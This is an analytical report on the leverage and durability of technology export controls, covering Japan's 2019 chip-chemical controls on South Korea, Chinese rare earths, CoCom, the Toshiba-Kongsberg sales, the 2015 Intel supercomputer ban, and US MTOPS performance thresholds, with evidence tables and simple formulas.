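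Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, estimated the effect using monthly trade data from January 2018 to May 2021. They compared Japan's exports of the three chemicals to South Korea with its exports of the same chemicals to other countries and of similar products to all countries. This removes changes that affected a whole country or a whole product, such as the pandemic. To check whether the results could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time as if the controls had applied to another product or country. They got similar results when they compared the chemicals with a weighted mix of other trade flows that had followed the same path before July 2019.

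Customs data for 2018 would have been a poor guide to what happened:

| Chemical | Japan's share of South Korean imports, 2018 | Cost increase the formula gives at σ = 5 | Estimated change in Japanese exports to South Korea, third quarter of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 88% | 70% | no clear effect |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | 10% | down 96.8% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | 6% | no clear effect |

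An analyst who ranked the chemicals by Japan's share would have expected trouble mainly in photoresist. The exact size of the fall in hydrogen fluoride is uncertain, since Makioka and Zhang gave a different figure, 87.9%, in the 2023 version of the paper, but both versions show that most of the trade stopped.

The scope of the controls explains much of this. Hydrogen fluoride can be used to make chemical weapons, so officials checked it more strictly. For photoresist, the new rules applied mainly to the kind used with EUV, which made up less than 1% of the customs category by weight. That low share is only part of the explanation, because EUV photoresist sold for $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, while Japanese shipments to South Korea in that category averaged about $150 a kilogram. One percent of the weight could have been around a quarter of the value, so a long stoppage might have been visible.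 Officials also relaxed the rules for some photoresist sales in December 2019.

South Korean companies quickly found other sources. The value of photoresist imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold in the first quarter of the controls. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, which suggests that buyers had switched to the expensive EUV kind. Samsung reportedly bought it from a joint venture between the Japanese company JSR and the Belgian research institute IMEC. Because this venture supplied a controlled product from outside Japan, counting all of JSR's output as Japanese would have exaggerated Tokyo's leverage.

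South Korea also imported more hydrogen fluoride from the United States and Taiwan, and its total imports of the chemical changed little. Makioka and Zhang estimated in 2023 that Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States had risen by 94.6%. In a summary of the work, they suggest that some of that hydrogen fluoride may have gone on to South Korea.

Their results for chipmaking machines are harder to believe. They estimate that South Korea's imports of these machines fell by 98.6% from the Netherlands and 97.4% from Germany in the third quarter of 2019, perhaps because chipmakers postponed purchases while they were unsure of getting the chemicals. The 2023 summary gave 54.7% and 72.6%. Demand for memory chips was also weak in late 2019, and chipmakers buy fewer machines when their sales fall.

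### Delay or denial

In July 2019 Japan tightened its licensing of these exports but did not ban them. Until then, an exporter could use one bulk licence for many shipments. Afterwards it needed a separate licence for each contract and had to give details of the product and its end user, and officials could refuse the application.

Delaying export licences affects a buyer very differently from refusing them. Suppose a licence takes 90 days and the buyer has 60 days of stock. If the seller applies for a new licence every week, the buyer runs short for 30 days and then receives weekly deliveries, each 90 days late. Another month of stock would have prevented the shortage. If officials refuse the licences, the shortage lasts until the buyer finds another source.

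Trade statistics record only shipments, so they can't directly distinguish a refused licence application from one still under review or an order the buyer never placed. The pattern over time gives some clues. South Korean photoresist imports from Japan jumped in July 2019, dipped for a few months and recovered, which fits stockpiling followed by delay. Hydrogen fluoride imports stayed low into 2021, so either Japan kept refusing licences or South Korean companies had switched to other suppliers and stayed with them.

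South Korean companies had help in moving. In August 2019 their government announced 7.8 trillion won (about $6 billion) over seven years for domestic production of 100 strategic products, including the three chemicals. The South Korean company Soulbrain expanded its production of very pure hydrogen fluoride, and Samsung began using the domestic product. Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry Breathes Easier as Japan Lifts Export Restrictions* gives trade association figures for how far dependence on Japan had fallen by the year before Japan lifted the controls in March 2023:

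| Chemical | Japan's share of South Korean imports, 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32.2% | 7.7% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 42.9% | 33.3% |

The polyimide figure for 2019 is twice Makioka and Zhang's figure for 2018, so the two probably count different products. The photoresist figures have the same problem. SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025) puts Japan's share at 93.2% in 2018 and 65.4% in 2024. If those figures are right, the formula with σ = 5 implies that losing Japanese photoresist would have raised costs by 96% in 2018 but only 30% in 2024.

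The average understates how much advanced chips still depend on Japan, because South Korean companies replaced the easier products first. Three Japanese companies hold 97% of the market for EUV photoresist, according to SemiMedia, and Japan still dominates the supply of the dry form of hydrogen fluoride that advanced nodes need.

The controls appear to have raised costs for South Korean buyers. Jeong In-gyo, a trade professor at Inha University, told Asia Business Daily that they had been paying 110 or 120 won for materials that could have cost 100. Makioka and Zhang followed four Japanese chemical makers whose combined sales fell every year from 2019 to 2021, by about 15% in total, while their South Korean subsidiaries sold more. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers four companies and has no comparison group, but it fits the idea that the controls moved production out of Japan.

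The South Korean case supports the claim that buyers adapt fast when another source already exists. It is much weaker evidence about a complete cutoff of something with no other source, because Japan never tried one.

### Rare earths and leverage in the other direction

The United States has most often been the country using chip chokepoints, but it depends on China for other goods, including rare earths, a group of metals needed for strong magnets such as those in electric motors. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026) cites International Energy Agency figures that put China's share of the world's refining capacity for strategic minerals at roughly 70%. At σ = 5, losing 70% of supply raises costs by 35%. Dependence on Chinese processing is nearly total for heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, and the cost increase given by the formula grows without limit as dependence approaches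 100%.

On September 29, 2025, the United States extended its export controls to foreign affiliates of restricted companies. Ten days later China announced new licensing requirements for rare-earth oxides, metals and magnet products. The two governments then met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend their measures for a year, leaving the decision on whether to restore them until late 2026.

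China's threat led Washington to suspend the affiliate rule within weeks. Camba accepts this but argues that the leverage will not last. After a dispute between China and Japan in 2010, rare-earth prices rose sharply, by some estimates tenfold, and Japan paid for new sources abroad. Companies in Australia, Canada, Norway and the United States are now building mines and refineries that could weaken China's position by the early 2030s. Buyers also have stocks to cover part of any shortfall before then. Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply for their electric and hybrid cars.

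Camba also claims that a rare-earth ban would hurt Chinese manufacturers by raising prices in China. This is one of the weaker parts of the argument, because an export ban normally leaves more material at home, which lowers the domestic price. Camba answers that traders would hoard, and cites a 40% rise in one benchmark price in August 2025 after a disruption to shipments. Hoarding could cause a spike like that, but it is hard to see how it could keep prices high through a long ban.

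China's low prices may have been the main reason its position lasted so long. Clayton and colleagues show that a powerful country can gain by selling cheaply, because cheap imports discourage other countries from building their own industries. It can also gain by committing not to use its power, since buyers then have less reason to look elsewhere. In their model, a government loses some future leverage whenever it makes a threat that buyers expect it to repeat.

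### Whether chip chokepoints last

Ansgar Baums, writing for the Stimson Center, argues that American officials based policy on chokepoints without testing the idea. He traces the idea to 2020 articles by Georgetown University researchers Carrick Flynn and Saif Khan. A national commission on AI, which had no member from the semiconductor industry, repeated it in 2021. Baums adds that the term has no clear definition, and that some experts use "choke point" and "leading position" interchangeably.

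The complaint about definitions is fair, because a leading position can give very little leverage. The absence of industry members is weaker evidence, since chip companies also have sales to protect. On testing, Clayton and colleagues use trade shares and elasticities to calculate how much harm a cutoff could do, but they don't check the result against actual cutoffs. Makioka and Zhang examine a real control, but its coverage is limited and the number of refusals is uncertain. So Baums is largely right that the evidence is thin, though that doesn't show the idea is wrong.

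His argument about incentives is more serious. Before the American controls of October 2022, Chinese subsidies for chips had achieved little, partly because Chinese technology companies preferred better and cheaper foreign products. The controls took that choice away and gave struggling Chinese suppliers customers they could not have won on their own. Chipmakers learn so much from production that those customers may help them more than another subsidy would.

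Camba replies that chips differ from rare earths in ways that make the American position last longer. Western companies developed the main methods for separating rare earths decades ago and can use them again if someone pays. Advanced chips also keep improving, so a country that catches up with today's chips is still behind. The history of EUV supports the first contrast, since a newcomer would need partners such as Zeiss as well as money. Camba adds that selling China slightly older chips keeps its companies dependent and funds the next generation of American chips.

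Camba expects Western governments under pressure to spend their way out of dependence on rare earths, and cites the American synthetic rubber programme of the 1940s as a precedent. But he gives much less weight to what the Chinese government might achieve by spending on chips under the same kind of pressure. His point about selling older chips is also an argument against strict controls, because a complete ban would end the dependence and revenue those sales create.

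People disagree partly because they judge leverage against different goals. A government that wants a concession in a negotiation needs its leverage to last a few months, and China's rare-earth controls lasted long enough for that. American chip controls are meant to hold back a whole industry, so they have to work for many years while the target tries hard to replace what it has lost.

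## Estimating how long a technology embargo holds

An embargo's legal dates are a poor guide to how long it works. The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc lasted from 1949 to 1994, but by the early 1970s Soviet buyers were already getting some banned chipmaking machines by the dozen. Embargoes usually weaken gradually, so an analyst can estimate how long one stays effective by listing the ways it might weaken and looking for dated evidence of each.

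| How an embargo weakens | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| The control list grows, so officials have more to check and allies have more to resent | Length of the list, licence applications, requests for exceptions |
| A partner government defects and allows sales that the others refuse | Sales by companies in member countries, disputes between members |
| Smugglers ship goods directly or through a third country (transshipment) | Seizures, court cases, sudden jumps in exports to the third country |
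| Suppliers outside the embargo offer a comparable product (foreign availability) | When the product appeared, how good it is, how many the supplier can make |
| The target country makes its own version (domestic substitution) | First working product, then production volume and quality |

Quantities matter as much as dates. One smuggled machine may teach engineers how a process works, but equipping an industry takes hundreds.

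### How CoCom worked and why its list grew

CoCom, the committee that ran the embargo, met in Paris and was not based on a treaty. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes it as a gentlemen's agreement with three secret lists, covering nuclear goods, weapons, and "dual-use" goods that have both civilian and military uses. A government that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc generally needed every member to approve an exception. For the less sensitive half of the dual-use list, governments could decide alone. Each country enforced the rules through its own laws and customs officers. CoCom had a permanent staff of about a dozen and could not punish a member that ignored the rules.

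In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) judge that this system worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members had agreed on a narrow list. American officials then pushed to widen the list. In 1976 a Defense Department task force argued that controls should concentrate on design and manufacturing know-how, because a country with that know-how can produce as many finished goods as it likes. The argument was sensible, but much of the know-how behind a military computer also goes into a civilian one, and the department's list of critical technologies eventually ran to 800 pages.

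The list of items under export control also grew for political reasons. Presidents Carter and Reagan used controls to punish Soviet behaviour such as the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Some of the trucks used in that invasion came from a Soviet plant with Western equipment, and the outcry in Congress gave officials good reason not to take anything off the list. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

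The American list also outgrew the one the allies had agreed to. Wrubel counts 214 categories of goods that the United States controlled in the late 1980s, of which only 124 were on CoCom's list. A Soviet buyer could legally get goods in the other 90 categories, or 42% of the total, from any other member country that made them, so the longer list did not always make the embargo stricter.

### Exceptions and defections

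During the thaw in relations in the 1970s, CoCom members asked for thousands of exceptions a year. The United States itself asked for many of them. In one case, the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviets build more accurate missiles.

A 1976 case shows how defection and foreign availability can work together. The Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, wanted to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. Washington refused, then changed its mind because French companies were offering the same kind of press. It asked CoCom for an exception, but CoCom refused because France had never admitted to selling any. According to Wrubel, the Soviet Union got its presses from France, and the American company lost the sale.

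An embargo can also tighten again after it weakens. After the invasion of Afghanistan, CoCom's members agreed to allow no more exceptions for the Soviet Union, and in January 1982 they held their first ministerial meeting in 25 years, according to the National Academies. An analyst who had extended the 1970s trend would have expected CoCom to collapse much sooner than it did.

But American pressure had limits. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions that also applied to European companies working on a Soviet pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions and honour their contracts.

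CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Wassenaar has 42 member countries, including Russia, and is not aimed at any particular country. Its members share a control list and exchange information about exports, but each decides for itself what to sell and to whom. EUV lithography machines are on the list, yet no member has to withhold them from China. A government can now depart from its partners' policy without breaking any rule, so a shared list is very weak evidence that an embargo is holding.

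### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sales

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved milling machines for ship propellers. A smoothly cut propeller makes less noise, which makes a submarine harder to track. Wrubel traces the Soviet interest to John Walker's American spy ring, which had told the Soviets that the US Navy could follow their submarines by the sound of the propellers. CoCom banned the sale of machine tools that could cut along three or more independent axes, which clearly included the machines the Soviet navy needed.

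According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. In 1981 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controllers. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that its machines had only two axes, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian ministry that its controllers were for less capable machines. Both ministries approved the exports. Four five-axis machines followed in 1983, disguised as drilling machines.

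Toshiba Machine had previously turned Soviet buyers away, but Lind and Mastanduno report that it reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling the Soviets similar equipment. One partner's defection thus encouraged smuggling from another, so an analyst who treats defection and smuggling as independent risks will overestimate how long an embargo can last.

The sales became a public scandal in 1987, about six years after the first contract. By one account, a Wako Koeki employee reported them to CoCom after trying to blackmail the companies. By another, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Anyone checking the public record in 1985 would have concluded that the ban on these machines was holding. Estimates of how long an embargo holds therefore tend to be too long when they rely on known violations, and the bias is worst for recent years.

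Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, which is too wide to be useful. The response is easier to document. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and nearly three years later the National Academies found that Japanese enforcement was far more rigorous than ever before.

### Smuggling and Soviet copies

Most smuggling attracted less attention. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) counts more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment that reached the Soviet Union in about ten years, including some that were not under export controls. It identifies over 300 companies in more than 30 countries that took part in illegal sales. Richard Mueller, a West German trader, reportedly had more than 75 companies for making such sales.

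Much of this information comes from a large collection of internal papers that a KGB officer, codenamed Farewell, gave French intelligence in 1981. The papers describe a yearly list of Western equipment and documents sought for Soviet military research. In the early 1980s the list had more than 3,500 entries, and Soviet agencies obtained about a third of them each year.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how long the West kept a wanted item out of Soviet hands. If the Soviet agencies had a one-in-three chance of getting each item every year, the average wait would be three years, and 87% of items would arrive within five. But the agencies probably got the easy items quickly and waited much longer for the hard ones. The estimate has other weaknesses. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) points out that Soviet officials had reasons to exaggerate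 their success. By their own count, about 30% of what they acquired was not under export control. Spies also stole a good deal of what the agencies acquired, and export controls do little to prevent that.

The three years also cover only the wait for a sample or a set of documents, and making the product took longer. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) matched Soviet microprocessors with the American chips they imitated and found gaps of four to seven years. The Soviet counterpart of Intel's 8086 came six years after the original. The CIA also suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of the 60 million microprocessors that non-communist companies shipped in 1983. If the same ratio held for all past output, a 20% learning rate with no spillovers would make a Soviet chip four to nine times as expensive to produce as a Western one.

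Copying was also becoming harder. Although generally alarmed by Soviet progress, the Office of the Secretary of Defense expected the gap in microelectronics to widen as chips grew too complex to copy connection by connection. The National Academies argue that a few stolen units of most products have little military value, because making them depends on the whole manufacturing process. They make an exception for "keystone" equipment, such as Bryant Grinder's machines, since a handful can produce large quantities of other goods.

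### How much CoCom delayed the Soviet Union

American officials made several estimates of the technological lead that CoCom was supposed to protect. The table includes a 1978 figure from Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export controls.

| Source | Field | Western or American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 years |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985 | Microelectronics in the mid-1970s | 10–12 years |
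| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985 | Microelectronics in the mid-1980s | 4–6 years |
| CIA, 1985 | Civilian computer technology, by date of first delivery | 3 to more than 10 years, depending on the component |
| National Academies, 1987 | Most dual-use technology | 5–10 years on average |

The estimates disagree on whether the Western lead was shrinking or growing. In 1982 the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. The Office of the Secretary of Defense agreed and blamed smuggled equipment. For the lead to shrink from 10–12 years to 4–6 in a decade, Soviet chipmakers would have had to cover 14 to 18 years of Western progress in ten. Yet in March 1985 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind in computers for the rest of the decade, and the National Academies saw no sign that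 it was closing the gap in dual-use technology generally. Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. The CIA's figures compare when each side first delivered comparable products, and the agency says that accounting for volume and quality would add at least several years to the gap.

The effect of an embargo is the target's actual lag minus the lag it would have had without the embargo. If Soviet chipmakers were six years behind and would have been four years behind under free trade, CoCom was responsible for two of those years. Nobody could observe the lag under free trade, so none of these figures measures what the embargo achieved. Mountain's figure has the same problem, because he estimated that controls contributed to a lead of two to five years but not how much of that lead they caused.

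The Soviet Union would probably have lagged badly even without the embargo. The CIA attributes Soviet weakness in computers mainly to the Soviet system. Planners could not adjust supplies when a design changed, secrecy kept engineers from learning about each other's work, and managers who had to meet production quotas gained little by trying anything new.

One Soviet purchase comes close to testing whether machines and instructions are enough to make a product in quantity. The Soviet Union bought a complete factory for plated-wire memory, an early computer memory, from a Japanese company, along with extensive documentation. The company handed over the plant in Yerevan in December 1976, the year it stopped making the product itself. The factory could produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5% of capacity. The CIA attributed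 the shortfall to poor Soviet metals, not to the Japanese equipment.

Lind and Mastanduno conclude from evidence of this kind that the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did. Their conclusion is convincing about what the Soviet Union could produce but less so about what it could obtain, because under free trade it could have bought many Western computers without learning to make them. A shortage of foreign currency would have limited those purchases, but CoCom probably limited them further.

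The economist Philip Hanson, whose 1981 study Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. That conclusion is reasonable, but it gives no number of years. The CIA's findings also suggest that the embargo partly missed its military target. The agency believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects and that ordinary industry suffered most of the shortages.

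A stronger test would compare Soviet lags in embargoed goods with lags in similar goods that Western companies could sell freely. Equal lags would suggest that the embargo did little. The comparison would be imperfect because governments tend to embargo the goods that are hardest to make. Without such a test, though, an analyst cannot apply a delay from the Soviet record to a country with a different economy.

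### The 2015 processor ban and TaihuLight

The dates are better known for a more recent case. In early 2015 the US government stopped Intel from supplying four Chinese institutions because it suspected that their supercomputers were being used for nuclear weapons research. *International HPC Activities*, a 2016 set of slides by Dongarra, who helps compile the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists them as the national supercomputing centers in Guangzhou, Tianjin and Changsha, and the National University of Defense Technology. The slides date the decision to February, while other accounts give April.

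In June 2016 a new Chinese supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the TOP500 ranking. It reached 93 petaflops, or 93 quadrillion operations a second, on the ranking's standard test (TOP500, 2016). The previous leader, Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, had reached 33.9 petaflops with Intel chips. TaihuLight used only processors designed and made in China.

The ban did not keep China from the top of the supercomputer ranking, but it is doubtful that it backfired within about a year by speeding up Chinese chip development. Deng Yuefan, a professor at Stony Brook University who also worked with a Chinese supercomputing center, told AsianScientist's *The Next Supercomputing Superpower* (2017) that the ban's impact was insignificant and that it had sped up work on TaihuLight's processor. However, that project was already well under way. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings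 with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, an article on TOP500's site, points out that TaihuLight was already due to use Chinese chips before the ban and that its timetable probably did not change. The organisation that built TaihuLight had also built a smaller machine in 2011 with an earlier chip from the same family.

TaihuLight was also in Wuxi, which was not on the list of blocked institutions, so it is poor evidence of how the ban affected those that were. Feldman reports that Tianhe-2 had been expected to get new Intel processors, which would have taken it to about 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight was running. After the ban, its builders had to plan the upgrade around Chinese chips, and in September 2016 Dongarra expected the upgrade to happen in 2017. Supporters of the ban can fairly say that it delayed the upgrade of Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou.

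TaihuLight was weaker than its ranking suggests. Its processor could do 22 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory, compared with about 7 for Intel's equivalent, so it spent more time waiting for data. On a test that depends more on memory than the one used for the ranking, TaihuLight reached only 0.3% of its theoretical peak. Programmers also had to rewrite software to use most of its cores, and one climate program grew from 20,000 lines to 100,000. Still, TaihuLight was doing real scientific work, since three of the six finalists for a leading prize in scientific computing that year had run their programs on it.

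The case that the ban backfired is stronger for later machines. Dongarra sums up the Chinese response as "Anything but from the US" and reports that China planned to build its next generation of supercomputers without American chips. According to Lind and Mastanduno, the National University of Defense Technology also got around the ban and obtained Intel processors for its supercomputers.

### Stating the estimate

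People who disagree about the 2015 ban are often answering different questions. An estimate of how long an embargo holds has to include which capability it delayed, by how much, and compared with what. The dates above are enough to set limits on the delay for two capabilities, assuming Tianhe-2 would have received its Intel chips between the ban and June 2016.

| Capability | Delay | Compared with |
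|---|---|---|
| Upgrading Tianhe-2 to about 100 petaflops | About half a year to three years, if the Chinese upgrade arrived in 2017 | The planned upgrade with Intel chips |
| China's first machine of about 100 petaflops | At most 16 months | The planned upgrade with Intel chips |
| Designing a Chinese supercomputer processor | No sign of any delay | The project already under way before the ban |

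Whether an embargo appears to have caused a delay can depend on the comparison used. The ban did delay China relative to what Guangzhou had planned to build. But an analyst who measured its effect by how far China trailed the United States would have found no delay, because China was ahead in June 2016. The United States was planning its own machines of about 100 petaflops for 2017 and 2018.

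## Setting a performance threshold for controlled computers

An export control on computers has to define which computers it covers. From 1984, the United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, jointly controlled exports of about ten machines, which they listed by name. Computers improved too quickly for the list to keep up, so in 1991 the two governments replaced it with a threshold for computing speed. The thresholds that American officials set over the next decade are a useful precedent for any control based on computing speed, including the American limits on AI chips since 2022.

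### MTOPS and the limits stated in it

The threshold's unit was MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which CoCom had adopted in 1990. A computer's rating depended on how fast its processors could calculate if they never had to wait, with an adjustment for the length of the numbers they handled. One MTOPS is roughly a million FLOP/s. Officials could work out the rating from the hardware without running any programs, but it gave them little idea of how fast the machine would do a particular job.

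*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the performance limits. The 1996 rules sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Exports to Western Europe, Japan and other close allies in Tier 1 needed no licence, while exports to Tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea were almost completely banned. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in Tier 3.

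| Date (from 1999, date of announcement) | Limit in MTOPS | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Supercomputers in general |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Supercomputers in general |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | Military buyers in Tier 3 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| January 1996 | 10,000 | Tier 2, including South Korea and Latin America |
| July 1999 | 6,500 and 12,300 | Military and civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
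| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |

These figures are not one series, so the rise from 195 in 1992 to 190,000 in 2002 does not mean that the limit doubled every year. Between 1996 and 2002, the limit for Tier 3 countries rose 73% a year for civilian buyers and 114% a year for military buyers. The military limit rose faster because it started lower and the distinction between the two groups ended in 2000. Single chips had separate rules. In January 2003 the government removed the licence requirement for most exports of general-purpose microprocessors but kept it for military users in countries such as China and Russia.

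With separate limits for military and civilian buyers, sellers also had to know which kind of buyer they were dealing with. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a licence to a Chinese military weapons research institute in Changsha. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory got IBM machines the same way, and IBM's subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine.

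### Finding the range for a limit

The 1996 limits drew on a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, argue that a limit makes sense only if three premises hold:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems.
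3. The computers have features that allow governments to control them.

Under the third premise, the lower bound for a limit is the speed of the fastest computer that a country of concern can get despite the controls, whether by building it or by buying a Western machine that nobody can keep track of. By 1995 these Western machines were faster than anything Russia, China or India had built.

Goodman and his co-authors looked at what makes a computer hard to track. Smuggling is easier if the machine is small, if dealers sell it in large numbers, and if the owner can upgrade it without the maker's help. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a $128,000 two-processor machine that an owner could expand to 18 processors, a configuration that cost $1.2 million. Companies' estimates of how many machines they could sell before losing track of them ranged from about 200 to several thousand.

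The study assumes that a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, once there is a second-hand market for it. This makes the lower bound fairly easy to forecast, because the machines that will set it in two years are already on sale. The study estimated the lower bound at about 4,200 MTOPS for 1995, 4,800 for 1996, 7,600 for 1997 and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade, which is growth of about 35% a year.

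The upper bound comes from the first premise. The researchers asked engineers for the least powerful computer that could do a given job, rather than the one they used. The answers were somewhat subjective, since few engineers had ever considered whether a less powerful one would do. Many jobs needed under 1,000 MTOPS, so export controls could no longer prevent them. Above the lower bound, one group of research and design jobs began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, such as battlefield surveillance, at about 10,000. A limit above 7,000 would remove controls on computers that the research and design group needed.

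In 1995, a sensible limit lay between about 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS. The study found very few important applications that needed between 4,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, so a limit of 7,000 would give up little security and spare exporters some paperwork. A cautious government would still choose the bottom of the range, to control everything it could.

The civilian limit of 7,000 fits this analysis. The military limit of 2,000 was less than half the lower bound, so a determined military buyer could probably evade it. It may still have been useful for prompting officials to review sales, but the officials who chose it could not explain to Congress's auditors how they had arrived at it.

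### The dispute over the evidence

Those auditors, at the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed the decision in 1998. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticises the Stanford study for giving no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and for not calculating what tracking them would cost. The study also did not assess whether countries of concern could use the computers for military purposes, although this was part of its assignment. The second premise therefore remained largely an assumption.

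Goodman answered the criticism about military uses by saying that the US government did not systematically collect the necessary data, and the study itself had recommended collecting it. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the study on controllability at a hearing published in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). He testified that companies had given the researchers substantial sales data in confidence, which the researchers could not publish. That may well be true, but outsiders still could not check the most important number in the study.

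Reinsch also argued that GAO should have asked whether anyone could control the components, since chips were on sale all over the world and buyers could combine them. GAO had instead looked for foreign availability and found little, because American companies dominated the market, their Japanese and German competitors had similar controls, and Russia, China and India could build only limited machines. Reinsch largely accepted these findings.

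Both positions are partly right. A control can fail without a foreign competitor if the controlling country's own products are too common to track. GAO counted 3,967 American computers of at least 2,000 MTOPS exported between January 1996 and September 1997, a number within the range where companies expected to lose track of them. But the looser rules had allowed many of those sales, so we can't conclude from the count that the machines were uncontrollable before the rules changed. GAO also asked government agencies for cases of countries of concern upgrading American machines beyond the limit, and they provided none.

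The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department agency that ran the controls, later announced that the study's forecast had proved correct because computers above 2,000 MTOPS were widely available by 1997. This is a weak test of the forecast because the study had put the uncontrollable level for that year at about 7,600 MTOPS, and wide availability in world markets does not prove that a blocked buyer could get such a computer.

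An Energy Department study of nuclear weapons work, finished in June 1998, provided some evidence on the second premise. The department concluded that faster computers could help China most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests, and that India and Pakistan might benefit from machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. If the Stanford estimates were right, most machines in that range could no longer be controlled. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, their 1998 follow-up, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker. They found it increasingly hard to identify uses that strongly satisfied all three premises.

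### Combining machines below the limit

A performance threshold applies to each computer separately, so it does not limit how many a buyer can own. In a 1999 report on technology transfers to China, a House select committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the committee also found that Chinese buyers were clustering lower-end machines, which means linking them to work on a problem together.

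GAO's export figures show how much computing power could be exported under the limit. In fiscal years 1996 and 1997, China bought 77 American machines with a combined rating of about 239,000 MTOPS, or 34 times the civilian limit. The average machine was rated at only about 3,100 MTOPS, and the machines went to various buyers, so nobody could have used them all as one computer.

Adding up ratings also exaggerates what a cluster can do. GAO rated a 1998 personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip at 408 MTOPS, so 18 of them have ratings that add up to more than 7,000. But the networks that linked such machines were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer. In tests that Goodman and colleagues cite, clusters often worked well with up to 8 or 12 workstations, but few programs ran much faster with more. Clusters did well at image analysis, which divides into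 independent pieces, and badly at weather prediction, where each piece constantly depends on results from the others.

For this reason, the 1995 study excluded clusters when it set the lower bound. That was defensible for tightly connected problems, but the limit offered little protection against uses such as codebreaking, which the study found clusters could handle. A government that cares about such uses has to track the total computing power a buyer acquires as well as the speed of each machine.

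### How long a fixed limit lasts

Even a well-chosen limit expires when ordinary computers reach it. Let P be the speed of an ordinary computer when the government sets the limit L, and let g be the yearly growth in that speed. After t years the ordinary computer has speed P × (1 + g)^t. Setting this equal to L and solving for t gives the lifetime of the limit:

t = ln(L / P) / ln(1 + g)

| Limit divided by ordinary speed at the start | Lifetime at 35% growth | At 60% growth | At 100% growth |
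|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 years | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| 10 | 7.7 years | 4.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 100 | 15.3 years | 9.8 years | 6.6 years |

Raising the limit from 10 to 100 times the speed of an ordinary computer only doubles how long the limit lasts, and it also frees every computer between those speeds from control.

Most new desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. If the government had kept the 1996 civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS, many ordinary office computers would have needed a licence for export to China. GAO's 1998 machine ran at 408 MTOPS, so desktop speeds had grown 57% to 76% a year. At those rates, desktops would have reached the limit in 2003 or 2004, about eight years after it took effect.

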